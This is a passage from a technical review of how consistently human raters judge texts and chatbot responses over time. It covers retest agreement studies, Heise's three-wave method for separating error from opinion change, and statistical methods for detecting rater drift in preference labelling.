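In language research, most published figures for repeat agreement come from shorter intervals than these. More than half of the 56 papers found in a review by Abercrombie and colleagues concern machine translation, where people judge the quality of translations. Where the review could establish the interval, annotators had usually repeated their judgments in the same session. Those figures are little help in predicting whether an annotator would give the same label next week. The papers that gave a reason for collecting repeats usually mentioned quality control, and none suggested that an annotator's inconsistency might be informative.

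In their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 annotators label texts for four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The annotators were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through the crowdworking site Prolific, where all had perfect approval ratings. Their repeat agreement averaged 74.2%.

| Task | Possible answers | Same annotator, two weeks apart | Different annotators |
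|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All tasks | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Two labels conflicted 33.3% of the time when they came from different annotators and 25.8% when they came from the same one. Roughly three quarters of the disagreement between annotators would therefore have appeared even if one person had supplied both labels.

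Agreement on a random sample would probably have been higher, because these texts were disputed. But Abercrombie and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study of hate speech, where repeat agreement was 74.5% among annotators from the same site after a similar interval.

The annotators were not clearly more consistent on tasks that people usually consider objective. They agreed with themselves most often when judging whether an expression refers to something, but offensiveness came second. The number of possible answers may partly explain this. If annotators used every answer equally often, chance alone would produce 50% agreement with two answers and 33% with three. Adjusting for chance agreement on that assumption would move offensiveness from second place to last, with a kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.61 for reference, 0.59 for whether one sentence follows from another and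 0.54 for sentiment.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use repeat judgments to explain why annotators disagree. If annotators repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, the question is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, the text may be ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two language researchers read the texts and classed each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their final classifications did not predict whether annotators agreed with each other or with themselves. The theory may be wrong, but the researchers' disagreement over the categories made this a weak test of it.

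The most direct evidence on preferences between AI responses is the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the user. Three days later, they compared the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

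If the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 79%. It would be wider if it accounted for only ten people having supplied them. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. A real difference in that direction is still likely, since slight preferences are easier to reverse.

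The study then tested its reward model only on the stronger preferences. The model predicted 72.8% of them correctly, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes as approaching the repeat agreement of 73.9%. A perfect model could score higher than 73.9%, though. If raters departed from their usual choice equally often on every pair, and we ignore ties, 73.9% agreement would imply that they did so about 15% of the time, and a model that always predicted the usual choice would be right 85% of the time. If raters were instead fully consistent on some pairs and guessed on the rest, the limit would be 74%. The real limit is probably between the two.

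Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a scale of up to 100. They found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same annotator had scored. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these 136 pairs, the prompt, response and AI model were identical, yet the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35.

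We can't calculate how often annotators contradict themselves from these 44 cases, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being contradictory. We would also need to know how many identical items received similar scores both times. Of the 683 pairs, 547 had scores less than 15 points apart. The rate would be 7% (44 of 591) if all 547 were identical repeats, and 100% if none were.

The 19.9% for similar items is not a good substitute, because the median annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their own similar pairs. Annotators with many such pairs must therefore have been more consistent than those with few. Either figure could be called the rate of inconsistency in PRISM, but they give very different impressions of the typical annotator.

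The cases are more useful for showing what kinds of contradiction occur. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 to annotators having no real preference. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache at 89 and later at 15.

They attributed 14 cases to preferences that people form on the spot, using whichever consideration comes to mind. In one, a user asked whether Kanye was a good role model and the chatbot gave a noncommittal reply, which the annotator scored 87 one time and 54 the other. The annotator may have seen the reply as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four more cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task. In one of these, the chatbot had just repeated the user's words, and the annotator scored the reply 47 one time and 1 the other.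 The remaining case involved a political statement on which the annotator seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

The researchers inferred these causes from the content and the scores, and other explanations are possible. In three of the eight PRISM examples they describe, one of the scores is exactly 50. An annotator might use the midpoint to avoid giving an opinion, so a 50 followed by a 100 may not be a change of mind. Scores may also depend on what the annotator saw just before. A polite greeting could seem excellent after several poor responses and unremarkable after several good ones. Comparing two responses side by side would remove some of this variation, so preference labels may be more stable than these scores.

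### Why the results can't be ranked

| Study | Raters and task | Interval | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton | Professionals in several fields, judging realistic cases | Same session to several months | Average reliability | 0.78 overall, 0.73 in medicine |
| Zhu and colleagues | People judging series of described cases | Varied | Average reliability | 0.78 |
| *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* | 3 experts, estimating a correlation | 4.5 months | Intraclass correlation | 0.22 (−0.27 to 1.00) |
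| Grimstad and Jørgensen | 7 software developers, estimating hours of work | 1 or 2 months | Difference between estimates; correlation | 71% on average; 0.7 |
| Ulery and colleagues | 72 fingerprint examiners, comparing prints | About 7 months | Share of decisions repeated | 89.1% of identifications, 90.1% of exclusions |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 16 crowdworkers, labelling disputed texts | 2 weeks | Percentage agreement | 74.2% |
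| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 chatbot users, comparing two answers | 3 days | Same answer preferred | 68.0% (73.9% strong, 58.6% slight) |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | PRISM annotators, scoring single responses | No planned interval | Difference between scores | 35 points on average in 44 cases selected for inconsistency; no rate |

The figures in this table can't be used to rank groups such as fingerprint examiners and chatbot users, because a correlation of 0.78, an agreement of 78% and a 78% difference between estimates are unrelated quantities. Even the agreement percentages follow different rules. The fingerprint study counts repeats of a particular first decision, with "inconclusive" available as a third option, while the chatbot study counts a later tie as a failure.

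The choice of items can matter just as much. The reliability of 0.78 applies to cases that vary about as much as a professional's ordinary cases. The two responses in a preference pair answer the same question and often come from the same model, so they may be much closer in quality. In the earlier example of restricted range, reliability fell from 0.80 on a varied set of responses to 0.50 on a set of similar responses. The formula for repeating an order gives 80% for random pairs from the varied set, but only 67% for random pairs from the set of similar responses.

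That drop of 13 points is larger than the gap between the 78% implied by the professional average and the 68.0% for chatbot users. The chatbot users may therefore have been just as careful as the professionals but had closer comparisons to make. We can't tell from the published results, because nobody has independently measured how close in quality the chatbot answers were. An AI system screened the pairs to find answers with substantially different content, but a personal answer and a general one can differ in content and still be about equally useful.

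### Difficulty, expertise and time

Difficulty has the clearest effect on repeatability. Ulery and colleagues found that examiners repeated their decisions notably less often on comparisons they had called difficult than on those they had called easy or moderate. Agreement was very high on some pairs of prints and very low on others. The researchers attributed much of the inconsistency to borderline cases, where an examiner has to turn a matter of degree into a definite category. Preference labels also require a definite choice on a matter of degree, and the lower repeat agreement on slight preferences fits the same explanation.

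In the text-labelling study, consistency varied more between texts than between annotators. The 16 annotators each repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 16.3 points across texts. Chance inflates the figure for texts more, because only 16 people judged each text, while each annotator judged 200 texts. After a rough correction for chance, the standard deviation is about 12 points for texts and 3 for annotators. Removing the least consistent annotators would therefore have done little to improve consistency in this study. It might help more in a project that screened its annotators less strictly.

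The effect of expertise is much less clear, because none of these studies gave experts and novices the same items to judge twice. Fingerprint examiners repeated about 90% of their definite decisions, but their question was technical and had a right answer, and they could decline to decide. The software developers were experienced too, and each gave at least one estimate that was double or half their other estimate for the same task. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite research in which weather forecasters were far more consistent than stockbrokers, though both groups are professionals. This may be partly because forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, while stockbrokers get feedback that is harder to interpret.

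The software study also tested whether more accurate experts are more consistent. Grimstad and Jørgensen had chosen their developers from an earlier experiment that compared estimates with the time the work took. The correlation between developers' error in that experiment and their inconsistency in this one was −0.3, so the less accurate developers were slightly more consistent. Excluding one unusual developer changed the correlation to 0.4, which is in the expected direction. With seven developers, we can conclude only that there was no strong and obvious link.

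Longer intervals probably reduce agreement, but comparisons between studies do not show this. Among the groups with a reported percentage, repeat agreement was highest for the fingerprint examiners, who waited the longest, and lowest for the chatbot users, who waited the least. Differences between the tasks must have outweighed any effect of the interval.

Comparing intervals within one study is fairer. Consistency fell with time in the two annotation studies mentioned earlier, but not in the software estimates. The developers' two estimates differed by an average of 77% for the four tasks they repeated after one month, and by 60% for the two they repeated after two months. With so few tasks, the difference between these averages probably reflects which tasks fell in each group. Still, the results suggest that most of the inconsistency was present within a month.

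An auditor who retests crowdworkers' preference labels on a random sample of pairs after a week or two might reasonably expect repeat agreement of around 70%. This estimate is loose because it rests on one small study of preferences and a few studies of other labels. Agreement near 90% would be a reason to check whether most pairs were easy, whether the raters remembered them, or whether someone removed the ties. Agreement near 50% on a two-way choice would mean that the raters repeated themselves no more often than chance, unless one answer was much more common than the other. Even careful raters might come close to 50% on pairs of almost equal quality.

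The best comparison for a retest result is an earlier retest from the same project that used the same kinds of pairs, interval and rule for ties. If agreement falls from 75% to 65% between the two, and both retests were large enough to rule out chance, something about the raters, the instructions or the responses has probably changed.

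## Telling a changed opinion from random error

When a rater reverses a choice two weeks later, they may have slipped on one of the two days, or they may have changed their mind. A developer can average out slips by collecting more labels, but if the rater has changed their mind, those labels mix an old opinion with a new one, and somebody has to decide which to train on. An ordinary retest cannot distinguish slips from changes of mind, which Smith and Stephenson call the fundamental problem with the design. A third round of judgments can separate the two if certain assumptions hold.

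### Why two occasions are not enough

Suppose raters score how much better one response is than the other for several hundred pairs, then score the same pairs again, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.56. If the scores are equally reliable both times and the errors are independent, then

r12 = reliability × stability

Here r12 is the correlation between the first and second occasions, and stability is the correlation between the true scores on those occasions. An r12 of 0.56 could come from a reliability of 0.56 and a stability of 1, which describes a noisy measure of a fixed opinion, or from a reliability of 1 and a stability of 0.56, which describes an exact measure of a changing one. Valera explains in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* that there is one equation and two unknowns. Judging more pairs would make the estimate of r12 more precise, but it wouldn't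 separate reliability from stability.

### Heise's solution

The sociologist David Heise published a way round this in 1969. Random error lowers the correlation between any two occasions by the same factor, however far apart they are, while real changes accumulate. With three occasions there are three correlations:

r12 = reliability × s12

r23 = reliability × s23

r13 = reliability × s12 × s23

The terms s12 and s23 are the stabilities over the first and second intervals. The third equation multiplies them because Heise assumed that a rater's first opinion affects the third only through the second. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

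reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

Dividing the third equation by the second gives s12 = r13 / r23, and dividing it by the first gives s23 = r13 / r12.

Two datasets can both have r12 and r23 equal to 0.56 but differ in r13. If r13 is 0.49, reliability is 0.3136 / 0.49, or 0.64, and stability is 0.49 / 0.56, or 0.875 per interval, so raters' opinions are changing. If r13 is also 0.56, reliability is 0.56 and stability is 1, so the scores are noisier but no opinion has changed. An auditor who stopped after two rounds could not distinguish the two cases, because r12 is the same in both.

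Valera describes 74 adults in the Philippines who took a test on family planning before a three-day training course, straight after it, and again six months later. Scores before and after the course correlated at only 0.59, which would look like poor reliability in an ordinary retest. But Heise's formula put reliability at 0.98 and stability at 0.60, so the test was precise, and the correlation was low because the course had changed how the participants ranked in knowledge.

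The method needs a lot of data. With 100 pairs and normally distributed scores, the gap of 0.07 between the two invented datasets has a standard error of about 0.07. It takes about 340 pairs to reduce the margin of error to 0.07. Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. When Valera applied the method to 30 school students' attitudes to the environment, the estimated stability for one of the two scales was above 1, the maximum possible correlation.

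### What the model assumes

Errors must be independent from one occasion to the next, so raters must not remember their earlier answers. Suppose opinions are fixed and the true reliability is 0.56, but memory raises the correlation between neighbouring occasions to 0.64 and doesn't affect the correlation between the first and third. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.73 and a stability of 0.875. Memory therefore makes the scores look more reliable than they are and makes fixed opinions appear to change. *A Note On Correlated Errors in Repeated Measurements*, a 1974 paper by James Wiley and Mary Glenn Wiley, extended the three-occasion model to allow for such errors, though models of this kind need further assumptions or a fourth occasion.

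Heise also assumed that reliability is the same on every occasion. Wiley and Wiley (1970), in *The estimation of measurement error in panel data*, replaced this with the assumption that the error variance is the same. Reliability can then change with the spread of true scores, as in the earlier examples of restricted range. They worked with variances and covariances instead of correlations:

error variance = V2 − (C12 × C23 / C13)

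V2 is the variance of the scores on the second occasion, and C12, C23 and C13 are the covariances between occasions. Suppose the error variance is 36 on all three occasions, and the score variance is 100 on the first two but 72 on the third, because by then raters see smaller differences between responses. Reliability is then 0.64 on the first two occasions and 0.50 on the third. Both methods always give the same reliability for the middle occasion, so an auditor who needs only one figure can use that one without choosing between the methods.

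Neither assumption is certain to hold for raters. Cernat, Lugtig and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing and relaxing assumptions in quasi-simplex models*, point out that people who answer the same survey repeatedly may learn to answer more consistently. Raters who are learning a set of guidelines could do the same, which would reduce the error variance and raise reliability. The method also can't detect a change that a whole pool of raters shares, because it relies on correlations, which stay the same if every score falls by five points.

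The most troublesome assumption is that the first opinion affects the third only through the second. People violate it when they change their minds and later change back. Coenders, Saris and colleagues (1999), in *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, showed with real and simulated data that even minor violations can badly bias the estimated reliability. In the example with a stability of 0.875, if a few raters returned to their first opinions and this raised r13 from 0.49 to 0.53, estimated reliability would fall from 0.64 to 0.59. Estimated stability would rise to 0.95, which would hide more than half of the change in opinion.

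Coenders and colleagues also found that estimates vary widely from sample to sample when stability is low, which makes the method least dependable when opinions are changing fastest. If reliability is 0.64 and stability is only 0.5, neighbouring occasions correlate at 0.32 and r13 is just 0.16. An error of up to 0.04 in r13 could put the estimated reliability anywhere from 0.51 to 0.85.

A good statistical fit doesn't prove that a model's assumptions hold. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, used a citation index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. Having four occasions let them test the model's fit, which was excellent. The model gave the counts a reliability of about 0.64, which would mean that clerical mistakes in the index made up over a third of the variance. That was hard to believe,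 so they counted one year's articles again in a different index. Comparing the two counts gave a reliability of about 0.94.

Their explanation was that each chemist has a lasting tendency to publish, and that the real number of articles varies around it from year to year. The four-year model had treated this variation as error. The counts measured each year's articles precisely, but they measured the lasting tendency much less precisely.

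Heise's formula also counts raters' moods as error, along with momentary slips, if moods on different days are unrelated. In the earlier example of raters who favour short answers, half of the variance in scores lasted from day to day. All three correlations are then 0.50, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.50 and a stability of 1. An auditor who wants to separate moods from slips needs a second measure on the same day, such as a matched set of pairs.

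These problems may be less common in practice than the worst cases suggest. Cernat and colleagues relaxed the assumptions one at a time for a range of questions from a British household survey, using five annual interviews. This changed the results in only four of 22 analyses. However, people are less likely to remember their earlier answers after a year than after two weeks, so an auditor who retests raters every two weeks can't assume the problems will be as rare.

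### Three rounds of binary choices

Correlations suit scores better than choices between A and B. For graded answers, Cernat and colleagues recommend polychoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the continuous judgments behind the answers are related. A latent Markov model is another option for categories. It assumes that a rater has a hidden preference for A or B, which may change between occasions, and that each recorded label has some chance of differing from the rater's preference at the time.

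In the simplest version, the flip rate e is the same for every pair, and so is the probability c that the preference changes during an interval. If each response is equally likely to be called A or B, the correlation between two sets of labels is twice the agreement minus 1. An agreement of 78% is therefore a correlation of 0.56, and Heise's formulas still work:

(1 − 2e)² = r12 × r23 / r13

1 − 2c = r13 / r23

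The table shows three sets of labels with the same agreement between consecutive occasions. The first two match the invented datasets above, and in the third, all the disagreement comes from real changes of opinion.

| | Error only | Error and change | Change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, first and second (also second and third) | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Agreement, first and third | 78% | 74.5% | 65.7% |
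| Flip rate | 12.6% | 10% | 0% |
| Preferences that change per interval | 0% | 6.3% | 22% |
| Same choice all three times | 67% | 65.3% | 60.8% |
| Only the first choice differs | 11% | 12.8% | 17.2% |
| Only the middle choice differs | 11% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| Only the last choice differs | 11% | 12.8% | 17.2% |

The clearest way to tell a changed opinion from random error is to check how often the second of a rater's three choices differs from the other two. Random error is equally likely on each occasion, so on its own it makes each of the three choices equally likely to be the odd one out. If the rater has lastingly changed their mind, the second choice matches either the first or the third, so the odd one out is always the first or the third. An auditor can count these patterns without fitting a model.

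### Converse, Achen and Zaller on unstable answers

Even if an auditor finds that nearly all the disagreement is error, the auditor still doesn't know what the error consists of or whether the rater had an opinion to begin with. Political scientists have argued about this since the 1960s, because people's answers to survey questions are very unstable. In one American survey from 1980, people answered questions about relations with Russia and government services twice, six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

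Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that many people have no real opinion even on prominent issues and, out of politeness to the interviewer, choose an answer almost at random. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, corrected for the vagueness of the questions and concluded that it caused nearly all the inconsistency in answers, with very little coming from the people answering. Converse himself had to rewrite some of the questions for members of Congress, who found the simple wording hard to answer.

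In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) objected that "measurement error" was little more than a name for unexplained variance. In their theory, most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues, and they answer a question by averaging the few that come to mind. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance and partly on what the person was thinking about recently. On this account, people construct a preference when asked rather than recalling one they already hold.

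One teacher in Zaller and Feldman's data wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Neither answer was a guess or a misreading of the question. Zaller and Feldman also cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans would allow communist reporters into the United States, but 73% would if they had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia.

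The theory can explain why people who think harder are more consistent. Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favour A. If they answer from the first one that comes to mind, they will choose A 80% of the time and repeat their answer 68% of the time. If they think of three considerations and follow the majority, they will choose A about 90% of the time and repeat their answer 81% of the time.

Zaller and Feldman tested the theory by asking people to explain their answers in two interviews a month apart. Among people whose remarks all favoured one side, 87% to 96% gave the same answer twice, depending on the issue. Among those whose remarks were evenly balanced, 50% to 59% did, though each of these groups had only 7 to 11 people. Part of this difference could arise even if people do not sample considerations, because someone who switched sides and justified each answer would make remarks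 on both. When interviewers asked for people's thoughts before the answer, the difference was smaller, with ranges of 73% to 88% and 54% to 63%. Zaller and Feldman attributed the weaker result to errors in classifying the remarks.

### What each account predicts for preference labels

If raters judge a pair three times and nothing lasting changes between the occasions, all three accounts predict the same pattern. Take the 78% agreement from the table. On Converse's view, raters might have a firm preference on 56% of pairs and guess on the other 44%. They would then make the same choice all three times on 67% of pairs (all of the 56%, plus a quarter of the 44%), and the first, second and third choices would each be the odd one out on 11%. The "error only" column has the same figures, but it is based on the assumption that raters have a preference on every pair and record it wrongly 12.6% of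 the time, as Achen's view would suggest. Raters who sample from fixed sets of considerations would produce these figures too. Feldman (1989), in *Measuring Issue Preferences*, similarly argued that the long stalemate over survey answers arose because studies with three interviews didn't contain enough information to test how well the rival models fitted.

A fourth judgment of each pair helps. If raters guess on 44% of pairs, their judgments will split two against two on 16.5% of all pairs, compared with only 7.3% if they have the same 12.6% flip rate on every pair. But raters with real preferences also make more errors on close pairs, and those with conflicting considerations waver most when the considerations are balanced. Both would produce a figure in between, so counting splits can identify widespread guessing but can't tell the other explanations apart.

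Experiments are better at separating the accounts. If the question is at fault, replacing "Which response is better?" with a precise criterion should raise repeat agreement. If raters are sampling considerations, their choices should depend on what they have just read. A rater who has spent ten minutes checking answers for factual errors might choose the more accurate response, and an hour later choose the friendlier one. Retests within a day would then agree more than retests a week apart, and Heise's method could register a shift in focus as a change of opinion. If raters have no preference, neither a clearer question nor the preceding task should make their choices much more repeatable, but many should call a tie when they can. Ghafouri and colleagues give two main explanations for contradictory scores in PRISM. Raters may have no real preference, which corresponds to Converse's account,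 or they may form one on the spot, which corresponds to Zaller and Feldman's.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, ran several experiments of this kind. In most of their surveys, people chose between two invented political candidates, described side by side, and were given the same choice again a few questions later. This is close to what a preference rater does. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their choice within minutes. Memory seems to have played little part, since none of the 9,472 people in an earlier study with the same design mentioned seeing a repeated question.

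Jenke and King compared four old survey questions with better-worded versions. The changes in consistency were small, went in both directions, and could all have been due to chance. People also did not become noticeably more consistent when the same question came just before both choices, even though this should have brought the same considerations to mind each time. Jenke and King conclude that much of the instability is intrinsic to human decisions, so people with fixed beliefs still vary in what they choose.

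To test this directly, Jenke and King told people that one candidate had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices. Always choosing that candidate gives the best chance of being right each time, but 45% of people didn't do this. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who sees four votes together may deliberately spread them, as an investor spreads money. The results on wording aren't decisive against Achen either. In another of their experiments, almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. The scale gave people more ways to differ, but the question was also much harder to understand. Jenke and King accept that sampling from considerations could be one source of the randomness they describe.

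Their results show that raters can be very inconsistent before they have had time to reconsider. An auditor who repeats pairs at two intervals, as suggested earlier, could therefore place some repeats later in the same session. If raters reverse 23% of their choices within the session and 25% after two weeks, lasting changes of opinion probably explain little of the disagreement.

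## Detecting drift in raters' standards

A change in a rater's standard may affect every later label, while a change of mind about one pair of responses affects only that pair's label. Correlations don't detect a shift that affects every score equally, as noted earlier, and repeat agreement can stay high if a pool of raters shifts only a little each week. To find drift, an auditor has to examine the standard, which can change in several ways.

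### What can drift

Suppose a rater scores four responses from 0 to 100, basing three quarters of each score on accuracy and one quarter on friendliness. The table shows the original scores and four ways they could later change.

| | Response P | Response Q | Response R | Response S | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy / friendliness | 10 / 50 | 50 / 10 | 50 / 90 | 90 / 50 | |
| Original scores | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
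| Rater becomes more severe | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Rater uses less of the scale | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 50 |
| Rater makes more random errors | 35 | 25 | 75 | 65 | 50 |
| Friendliness now counts for three quarters | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 50 |

Severity is the only one of these that changes the average, so an auditor who tracks average scores would miss the others. Using less of the scale leaves the responses in the same order. Random errors and new criterion weights both put P above Q and R above S, so they would be hard to tell apart from one set of scores. A retest would separate them, because a careless rater would make different errors the second time, while a rater who now values friendliness would give much the same scores again.

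*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) describes statistical indices for finding raters whose accuracy or use of the scale changes, and applies them to the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature. Measuring accuracy requires a reference, such as scores that experts have agreed on. Most preference pairs have no agreed answer, so a labelling project would have to measure accuracy on the plainly unequal pairs suggested earlier as attention checks.

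### When the instructions change

Raters may also change their standard because their instructions change. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values and that much of the detailed style guidance is gone. If a labelling project had asked raters to apply the old style rules and then dropped them, its labels from before and after the change would differ even if every rater followed the instructions perfectly. A developer who pooled those labels would be training on two standards.

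Timing alone doesn't reliably distinguish drift from the effect of new instructions. A change of instructions has a known date and applies to everyone, while drift can start at different times in different raters, but raters may also take weeks to absorb new rules. A better method is to use both sets of instructions in the same week. The auditor gives randomly chosen raters the old instructions and the others the new ones, and asks both groups to judge the same anchor items, which raters will judge again at later dates. If raters prefer the response with a safety warning in 60% of pairs under the old instructions and 45% under the new ones, the instructions account for the 15-point difference. If the figure under the new instructions is 38% six weeks later, and the drop is too large to be due to chance, the further 7 points are drift.

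### The many-facet Rasch model

Examination boards have to deal with severity because some candidates get a harsh examiner and others a lenient one. Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, published by Linacre in 1989, which estimates the quality of each response and the severity of each rater together. For neighbouring scores k − 1 and k,

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − β − d_k

P_k is the probability of a score of k, θ is the quality of the response (or the ability of the person who wrote it), δ is the difficulty of the task, β is the rater's severity, and d_k is the difficulty of getting from a score of k − 1 to k. Some versions multiply the right-hand side by a constant of 1.7. With only two scores, pass and fail, the curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. If θ is 1 and the other terms are 0, the rater passes the response 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 would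 pass it 50% of the time.

Analysts can study drift by adding a term for each period, such as a day or a week. The term shows whether raters as a group have become stricter, but it stays at zero if half of them become stricter by 0.5 and half become more lenient by 0.5. A fuller version replaces β with β_rt, a separate severity for each rater r in each period t.

The model depends on the difference between response quality θ and rater severity β_rt, so adding 1 to both leaves every probability unchanged. If responses are better in week six than in week one and every rater is stricter by the same amount, the scores will look the same and the model can't detect either change. Anchor items solve this because their quality is fixed. Raters who work in both weeks can also link them, but only if their severity hasn't changed, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. A developer collecting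 preference data on improving models can't assume that the average response is equally good each week, so it needs anchor items.

Estimating a separate severity for every rater in every period also spreads the data thinly. A Bayesian version of the model from 2022 therefore links neighbouring periods:

β_rt ~ Normal(β_r,t−1, σ_r)

The model assumes that a rater's severity is probably close to what it was in the previous period, and σ_r, the standard deviation of the change, measures how much that rater drifts. Suppose we know that a rater's severity was 0 last week, and this week's ratings alone give an estimate of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.4. If σ_r is 0.2, the model treats most of the apparent change as noise and estimates 0.12. If σ_r is 0.8, it estimates 0.48.

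In simulations, this link improved the severity estimates in every condition, and it helped most when only two raters scored each response. In a trial, ten raters each scored the same 134 real essays over four days. One became more lenient, two became stricter, and one changed noticeably from day to day, while the other six were fairly stable. Three more raters were told to drift in particular ways, and the model recovered all three patterns.

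Some raters drift erratically. *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points* reproduces results for five raters whose severity followed no predictable pattern, although the same rater was always the strictest. The linked model can give an erratic rater a large σ_r, but neighbouring periods then add little information about that rater's severity.

### Rescoring old responses

A simpler way to compare standards is to give old responses to the current raters. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, call this trend scoring. When an examination reuses a question, the current raters rescore some responses from the earlier sitting, and the organisers compare the two sets of scores. Because the responses are the same, a difference in scores suggests that the standard has changed.

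However, the usual analysis can go badly wrong because organisers often choose equal numbers of answers from each score category, so that rare scores are well represented. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example in which 80% of answers pass on the first occasion. A second rater working at the same time passes 90% of the answers that the first rater passed and 40% of those that the first rater failed, and so also passes 80% overall.

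Suppose that the organisers rescore 50 passes and 50 fails some years later, and the standard has not changed. The new raters will pass 45 of the old passes and 20 of the old fails, so the sample's pass rate rises from 50% to 65%. The rate rises because fails were overrepresented in the sample, and some of those answers had failed by chance with their first rater. A paired t-test gives a value of about 3.1, which could be mistaken for clear evidence that raters have become lenient.

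The same sample could hide real drift. If the new raters are stricter and pass 75% of the old passes and 25% of the old fails, they will pass half of the 100 answers, and the test will show no change. Yet in the original mix of answers, the pass rate would have fallen from 80% to 65%. McClellan and colleagues note that some samples leave a study with effectively no power to detect drift.

Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that this problem affects exact agreement as well as the t-test, and McClellan and colleagues extended the result to kappa. The figures below all describe raters whose standard has not changed.

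| Share of the rescored answers that first passed | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 0.525 |
| 80% (the original share) | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 |

Agreement rises down the table while kappa falls, so an auditor could report either an improvement or a decline. The odds ratio, another measure of association, is 13.5 in all three cases, but it is unclear how best to use it with more than two possible scores.

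Donoghue and Sgammato propose grouping answers by the score they first received and, within each group, comparing the new scores with those that a second rater gave at the time. In the example of stricter raters, answers that first passed now pass 75% of the time instead of 90%, and answers that first failed now pass 25% of the time instead of 40%, so the drift is obvious. A combined test can then pool the results across groups. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 rescored answers, this method had good power to detect drift and raised slightly fewer false alarms than expected, while the usual analysis was not effective.

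The remedy requires second scores from the first occasion. Reweighting the sample to match the original mix of scores also corrects the average, but Donoghue and colleagues warn that the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

Preference labels have a safeguard if the auditor names the responses A and B at random, because about half of the first choices in any sample will then be A. The problem returns if the auditor selects pairs by what raters chose. Suppose raters have a flip rate of 20% and usually prefer the longer response in half of all pairs. If they rejudge 100 pairs in which they chose the longer response, they will choose it again in about 68, and an auditor could mistake this for a new preference for shorter responses. Sampling old pairs at random avoids the problem.

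An automated scorer can also provide a fixed point of comparison. Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014), in *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, evaluated whether e-rater, an automated essay scorer, could help keep scoring stable over time. An unchanged program gives the same essay the same score every year, so a growing gap between its scores and the raters' could mean that the raters have drifted. It could also mean that people now write in ways the program scores differently. A labelling project could use an AI judge in the same way if the judge's version and prompt stay fixed. However, new AI models often write differently from old ones, so the auditor would need to check any gap with anchor items.

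### How much examiners drift

The evidence from examinations ranges from drift that ruined an adjustment for severity to drift that barely affected anyone's score.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters over five successive periods of the Golden State Examination in California. The raters drifted towards the average, so the strict ones became more lenient and the lenient ones stricter. That would raise agreement between raters, though not necessarily their accuracy. Some of the apparent drift could be regression to the mean, because the most extreme estimates in the first period probably included some random error.

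During scoring, Hoskens and Wilson gave feedback on severity to the table leaders who supervised the raters. Their planned comparison with a control condition failed, probably because the two conditions contaminated each other through the table leaders. A labelling company that wants to test feedback should therefore assign whole teams to receive it or not, and keep the two groups' supervisors separate.

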